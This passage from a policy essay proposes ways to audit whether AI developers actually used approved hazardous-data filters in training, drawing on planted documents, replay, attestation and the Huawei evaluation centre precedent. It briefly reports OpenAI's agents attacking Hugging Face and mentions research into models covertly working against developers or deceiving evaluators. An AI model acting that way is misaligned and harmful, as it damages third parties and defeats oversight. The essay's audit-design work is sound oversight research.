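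*Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) plants invented facts in natural prose and can test for them by asking the trained model ordinary questions, even after further training. These facts were also more likely to survive data filtering than older marks, which often repeated an odd string of text. For a hazard audit, the auditor would want routine cleaning to leave the marked documents in and the approved filter to remove them.

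The auditor could therefore plant two groups of harmless articles containing invented facts. The first group would include enough technical terms from the approved word list for the filter to remove it, and the second would not. If the model reproduced facts from both groups, the developer had probably not used the approved filter on that data. If it reproduced only those from the second group, the filter had probably worked. The second group is essential because a model that reproduced none of the facts might have been trained on them without memorizing them.

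This test would miss a developer that filtered the marked data correctly but also trained on a different hazardous collection that the auditor had never marked. The auditor also has to keep the marks secret, since a developer that recognised them could remove those articles by hand. Planted documents would therefore be better at exposing mistakes than determined deception.

### How the methods compare

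An auditor of a large model could combine these methods without waiting for better cryptography. Random samples and planted documents would probably expose a wrong threshold or a forgotten collection, and replaying a few segments of the training run would help connect the files to the weights. A small amount of unlisted text used in a few training steps could still escape these checks, and only a complete and exact replay would reliably reveal it.

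| Evidence | What it can show | Main assumption | Cost | Largest scale tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the filter on random picks | The committed files passed the approved filter | The developer trained on those files | At most about 0.25% of training computation | Developers' own filter runs on 410 million documents |
| Compute accounting | The developer did not add a large amount of training | The auditor knows about all the chips and how efficiently they ran | Little computation, but detailed records | Mainly proposals |
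| Memorisation test | The model trained on most of the listed data | Recent training leaves a measurable trace | About 1.3% of training computation | 1 billion weights |
| Exact replay | A chosen step used exactly the listed data | The auditor replays enough steps | About five times the normal training cost, if different types of chip must agree | 1.6 billion weights for pretraining, 14 billion for fine-tuning |
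| Attested hardware | A known program ran on a genuine chip | The keys are secret and the program records its inputs | Below 7% for answering questions with an 8-billion-weight model | Answering questions with a 70-billion-weight model |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | A training step followed the rules | The proof covers every part of the step | 15 to 22 minutes per step | An image model with 10 million weights |
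| Zero-knowledge proof of a test score | The committed weights achieved the score | Customers use the same weights | 131 seconds for the main operations | 13 billion weights |
| Planted documents | The model learned from particular marked text | The developer cannot recognise the marks | Little computation, but planning before training | Abstracts and blog articles in pretraining data |
| Hazardous-knowledge test | The model can answer hazardous questions | The questions represent the real hazard | Very low | Any model that the auditor can question |

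## Which of the centre's arrangements would suit an audit of an AI developer?

An audit of an AI developer could keep the centre's vetted specialists, confidential access and yearly public verdict. But the inspectors should work for someone other than the developer, choose the evidence themselves, and check that the audited filter was used in training before they approve anything. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. None of their announced plans appears to include that check.

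### The audits and laws of 2026

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised independent evaluators permanent access to the company. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

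A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had started work. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture (the design of its network). An auditor can rerun a data filter without knowing the architecture but needs it to replay a training step, so METR could do only the first, easier half of a filter audit unless Anthropic made an exception.

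SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is the evaluator whose subject is closest to the filter, but it has less access. It is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. It is in the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic told Reuters it would consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the review.

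OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, notes that OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive includes checkpoints, source code and training data. Those are most of the materials a filter audit needs, but the assessors with the most specific plans will use them to study other things. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developer's intentions. Transluce will spend six weeks on OpenAI's alignment evaluations, which test for behaviour such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* limits the work to evaluations done after pretraining, so a pretraining filter would be outside its scope.

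The White House accord, which six companies signed on 29 September, could in principle cover the data filter. The companies agreed to control risks in areas such as biosecurity and chemical threats "during training and deployment", and to have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls operate as intended (as quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). If a developer counted its filter as one of these controls, the auditor could hardly conclude that it operated as intended without asking whether the training run had used it. But the developer can decide what to count as a control. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026), and it sets up no common auditor or single method of testing (Business Standard, *US AI accord*).

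Two states have gone further towards formal auditing. Illinois SB 315, which The Decoder lists among the transparency bills Anthropic backed, provides for annual audits from 2028, and California has a registry of auditors. An annual audit can show whether the filter was used only if its scope includes the training records, and registration alone does not entitle an auditor to see those records.

The fullest proposal for such audits, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), came before any of these pledges. It proposed four assurance levels, from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous checks that should withstand deliberate deception. Its authors include people from METR, Apollo and Transluce. For a data filter, random samples and planted documents mainly catch mistakes, so they would suit the lower levels. The highest level would need something close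 to a complete replay of the training, which nobody has managed for a large model.

### Who should pay and employ the inspectors

Huawei employed the centre's staff, and the yearly audits found no serious sign that this distorted the staff's findings. The National Security Adviser defended the arrangement in 2013, mainly on the grounds that employees could get access that outsiders might not. METR's staff work for a separate nonprofit and still use Anthropic's systems, which weakens that defence.

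An AI audit should therefore use inspectors whom the developer does not employ. Developers should still pay for the audit, but through a levy that an independent board sets, so that no company can shrink the inspection by cutting its budget. The board should also set the inspectors' pay, so that no developer can reward them as Huawei's British chief executive could reward the centre's director with a bonus.

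The strongest objection is that inspectors can depend on a company that doesn't pay them. METR took no payment from Anthropic for an eleven-week study that ended in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. But Anthropic and OpenAI choose their reviewers, and an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. That reason remains despite Anthropic's rule that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and the conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

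Fixed terms for inspectors would help more. If a board appointed them for, say, three years and only the board could remove them, a developer could not punish a bad report by ending the contract. Ernst & Young checked whether Huawei influenced the centre, but nobody outside GCHQ checked the centre's technical work. An audit of an AI developer should correct that weakness, and a second team could repeat a few audits each year and compare the results.

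### How many inspectors it would take

In 2019 the centre completed 42 evaluations of products and four of operators' networks, and it ended the year with 39 employees. That is about 0.85 staff-years per evaluation, including the time of managers and of the engineers who matched the eight builds.

Suppose that one body audits the six companies that signed the White House accord (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI), and that each company has two pretraining runs and six later rounds of training to check in a year. The table shows how many inspectors the body would need under three assumptions about the work.

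| Assumption | Inspectors per developer | Inspectors for six developers |
|---|---|---|
| Each check takes as long as one of the centre's evaluations | 7 | 41 |
| Each check takes twice as long | 14 | 81 |
| Each developer needs a staff as large as the centre's | 39 | 234 |

The effort per check is the weakest of these assumptions, because nobody has done such an audit at a large developer. Recent assessments suggest that the first row is at least reasonable. METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic took about half a staff-year (the equivalent of two and a half people working full time) to answer one main question. Apollo plans to have six people spend four months at OpenAI assessing four claims, which is also about half a staff-year per claim if they all work full time.

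Some security specialists think such numbers are far too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, and warned that METR's six would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He is probably right about auditing a whole company, for which the last row is a better guide, but a filter audit has a much narrower scope.

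Finding even 41 people could be hard. In nine months of 2015 the centre received 359 applications and gained eight recruits. Filling 41 posts at that rate would take almost four years, assuming nobody left or failed the vetting. The body could make recruitment easier by requiring the highest clearance only for the few inspectors who read hazardous documents, since comparing hashes and checking job records doesn't require it. The developers' engineers could also prepare the evidence for the inspectors to verify, as Huawei's engineers eventually did.

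AI tools are a less certain way to save labour. After OpenAI's agents attacked the software company Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers', according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

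### Where the data should stay

Huawei sent its source code to Banbury, but only after hesitating for a long time to let it leave China. An AI developer would have even stronger reasons to refuse to hand over its data. The training data is valuable, and the documents that the filter removed are dangerous, because together they form a collection of hazardous text that has already been sorted. An auditor who copied that collection would give thieves another place to steal it from.

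Attackers do target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that somebody stole one of its access keys for public models in March and ran up substantial charges. In May attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses.

The data should therefore stay on the developer's premises, and the inspectors should work there on computers they control, taking away only hashes, records and results. This gives the developer more opportunity to cheat, because a developer that controls the building could show the inspectors a clean copy of the data. Hashes committed before training would expose a copy prepared later, as long as the inspectors kept those hashes elsewhere. They could do so with little risk, because the hashes would be almost useless to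 a thief.

The inspectors also need to read very little hazardous text to check that the audited filter was used in training. They sample documents that the developer trained on, and if the filter worked, it let those documents through. Somebody needs to read what the filter removed only to judge whether it removes the right material, which is a separate job.

### Who chooses the evidence

The centre, the NCSC and the operators agreed each year which products to examine. An AI audit could use a similar joint plan, because the developer knows which models it intends to release and where hazardous text is likely to be. But once the plan is agreed, the inspectors alone should choose the documents, the training steps and the people to interview. The Oversight Board insisted that the NCSC be free to choose products, but in 2020 a contract still restricted that freedom.

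OpenAI has kept more control than this. In many cases it approves who joins the assessors' teams, and it can choose which staff they speak to, according to Mother Jones. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's pledge. In that report, as reposted by HeadTopics (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee without prior approval approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, and that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations.

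Informal conversations would be especially useful in a filter audit, because an engineer may remember an unlisted folder that random sampling would miss.

AI inspectors should also be able to search the developer's live records of training jobs, data files and checkpoints, much as the NCSC had engineers search Huawei's live database in Shanghai. Relying on deliveries left the centre without the full code for years. In October METR proposed similar access for experiments on unreleased models: access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's, including the training code.

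A developer could reasonably object that such searches would expose secrets unrelated to the filter. The Shanghai method is a compromise in which an inspector chooses the query and watches while an employee runs it and the result appears. The company can't prepare the answer in advance, and it doesn't have to open its other files to the inspector.

### When the inspectors should have the proof

After operators had installed Huawei's equipment, the centre tried to prove that the software on it matched the source code it had inspected. It took more than eight years to confirm a match for software that operators could use. Huawei could rebuild its software, but an AI developer can't realistically repeat a large training run to replace a missing record, so the inspectors have to start earlier than the centre did.

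Before training, the developer would commit to the exact filter, its settings and the tokenised files, and the inspectors would run the filter on a random sample. During training, they would replay a few segments and check that the checkpoints followed from the listed data. Before release, they would examine any later training and compare the final weights with the model customers would use. Similarly, the American laboratories that build voting software compile the program before the government certifies it.

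Most of this work could be done during training, and only the last stage would have to wait until the end. That would limit the delay, which is a serious objection because developers compete over release dates. The computation needed is also modest. OpenAI used 2.1 million chip-hours to train gpt-oss-120b. If the proportions from the earlier experiments held for a model of that size, rerunning the filter on all the data and testing for memorisation would together take about 33,000 chip-hours, or about 1.6% of the training. An exact replay that works on different types of chip would take far more. For now, an auditor should accept weaker evidence and state plainly what the checks could have missed.

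Developers would also want to improve their filters between audits. The inspectors could review only the changes, as long as each version had its own commitment and approval.

### What should follow when proof is missing

The Oversight Board gave three favourable verdicts even though the centre had not matched the source code it inspected to the software in use. The board reduced its assurance in 2018, but this had no automatic consequence for Huawei, which had already rejected the centre's 2016 report on its builds without any apparent penalty. An AI audit should set the consequence in advance. If the inspectors can't confirm by an agreed date that the approved filter was used in the training run, the developer should lose the right to claim that it filtered the model's data, and should protect the model as if the data were unfiltered.

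The developer of a closed model might then need stricter controls on questions about biology. The developer of an open-weight model should withhold the weights until it has explained the gap, because it can't recall them once people have downloaded them.

This rule could be harsh on an honest developer that had lost a log file. But it only puts the burden of proof on the developer and doesn't imply that it cheated. The developer could respond by paying for more replays, and a lost record for one step would matter much less than an entire unfiltered collection.

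Many people think that only a regulator with legal powers can enforce the rule. Anthony Aguirre, the president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, welcomed an American executive order in June but said that "voluntary frameworks are not enough" (*FLI President on the White House Executive Order*, 2026). Amodei has moved in the same direction. The Decoder reported that he has called for compulsory testing by qualified outsiders and a government agency able to block dangerous models, much as the American aviation authority inspects aircraft before they fly. In November his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law with five elements, including auditing and embedded evaluators.

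The Huawei case supports much of this view. A company can withdraw from a voluntary arrangement, miss its deadlines or never join. Even the accord's signatories acknowledged that turning their commitments into law might make sense.

Yet British officials had the legal power to block BT's contract and did not use it because they thought the consequences would be too serious. A regulator might likewise hesitate to stop a valuable AI model. Legal power also would not have helped the centre rebuild a program from incomplete code unless somebody had known what was missing.

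A law is therefore necessary to make unwilling developers take part and to impose consequences, but record-keeping should begin before one is passed. A law passed in 2028 could require better records from then on, but it could not recover the missing records of a model trained in 2026.

### What the public should learn

The centre's Oversight Board published frank criticism, but its reports stopped after 2021. An AI auditor should have to publish by a fixed date, so that neither the developer nor a minister can withhold a report unnoticed. For each model, the auditor should publish which version of the filter it approved, how many training documents it sampled, how many of those should have been removed, and which parts of the training it could not check.

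Companies worry that such reports would reveal trade secrets. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI first sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Under the October agreement, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risk but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may challenge in public.

A company may want to redact much of the evidence in an evaluation. A separate METR study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and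 could help other companies speed up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

METR disagreed with the company despite the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers learned of the disagreement but could not examine all the evidence behind it.

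A filter audit should need fewer redactions. If an auditor reports that the approved filter would have removed none of 3,000 documents sampled from the training data, competitors learn almost nothing about how to build the model.

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) raises a more basic doubt about auditing in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She values outside evaluators, but thinks that talk of verification is premature when companies make few standardised claims and nobody has a settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. She wants the evidence itself to be public, so that standards don't rest on opaque judgement. Her doubt applies less to the filter, because "we trained this model only on data that passed this filter" is a precise claim that an inspector can test.

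One could go further than Cotra and argue that good public tests make confidential inspection unnecessary. Anyone could repeat the tests, so nobody would have to trust a small group of cleared inspectors or worry about who paid them. The tests would also measure what the public cares about most, which is what the model can do, since even a perfect record of its training data would not reassure people if the model gave dangerous answers.

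This is a good reason to test every model, whatever its records show. But *Deep Ignorance* found that a low score can come from suppressed knowledge as well as from filtering, and the difference matters if somebody can retrain the model. Outsiders can retrain and retest any model with public weights to look for suppressed knowledge. For a closed model, they would need the developer's permission and some assurance that they had the right copy.
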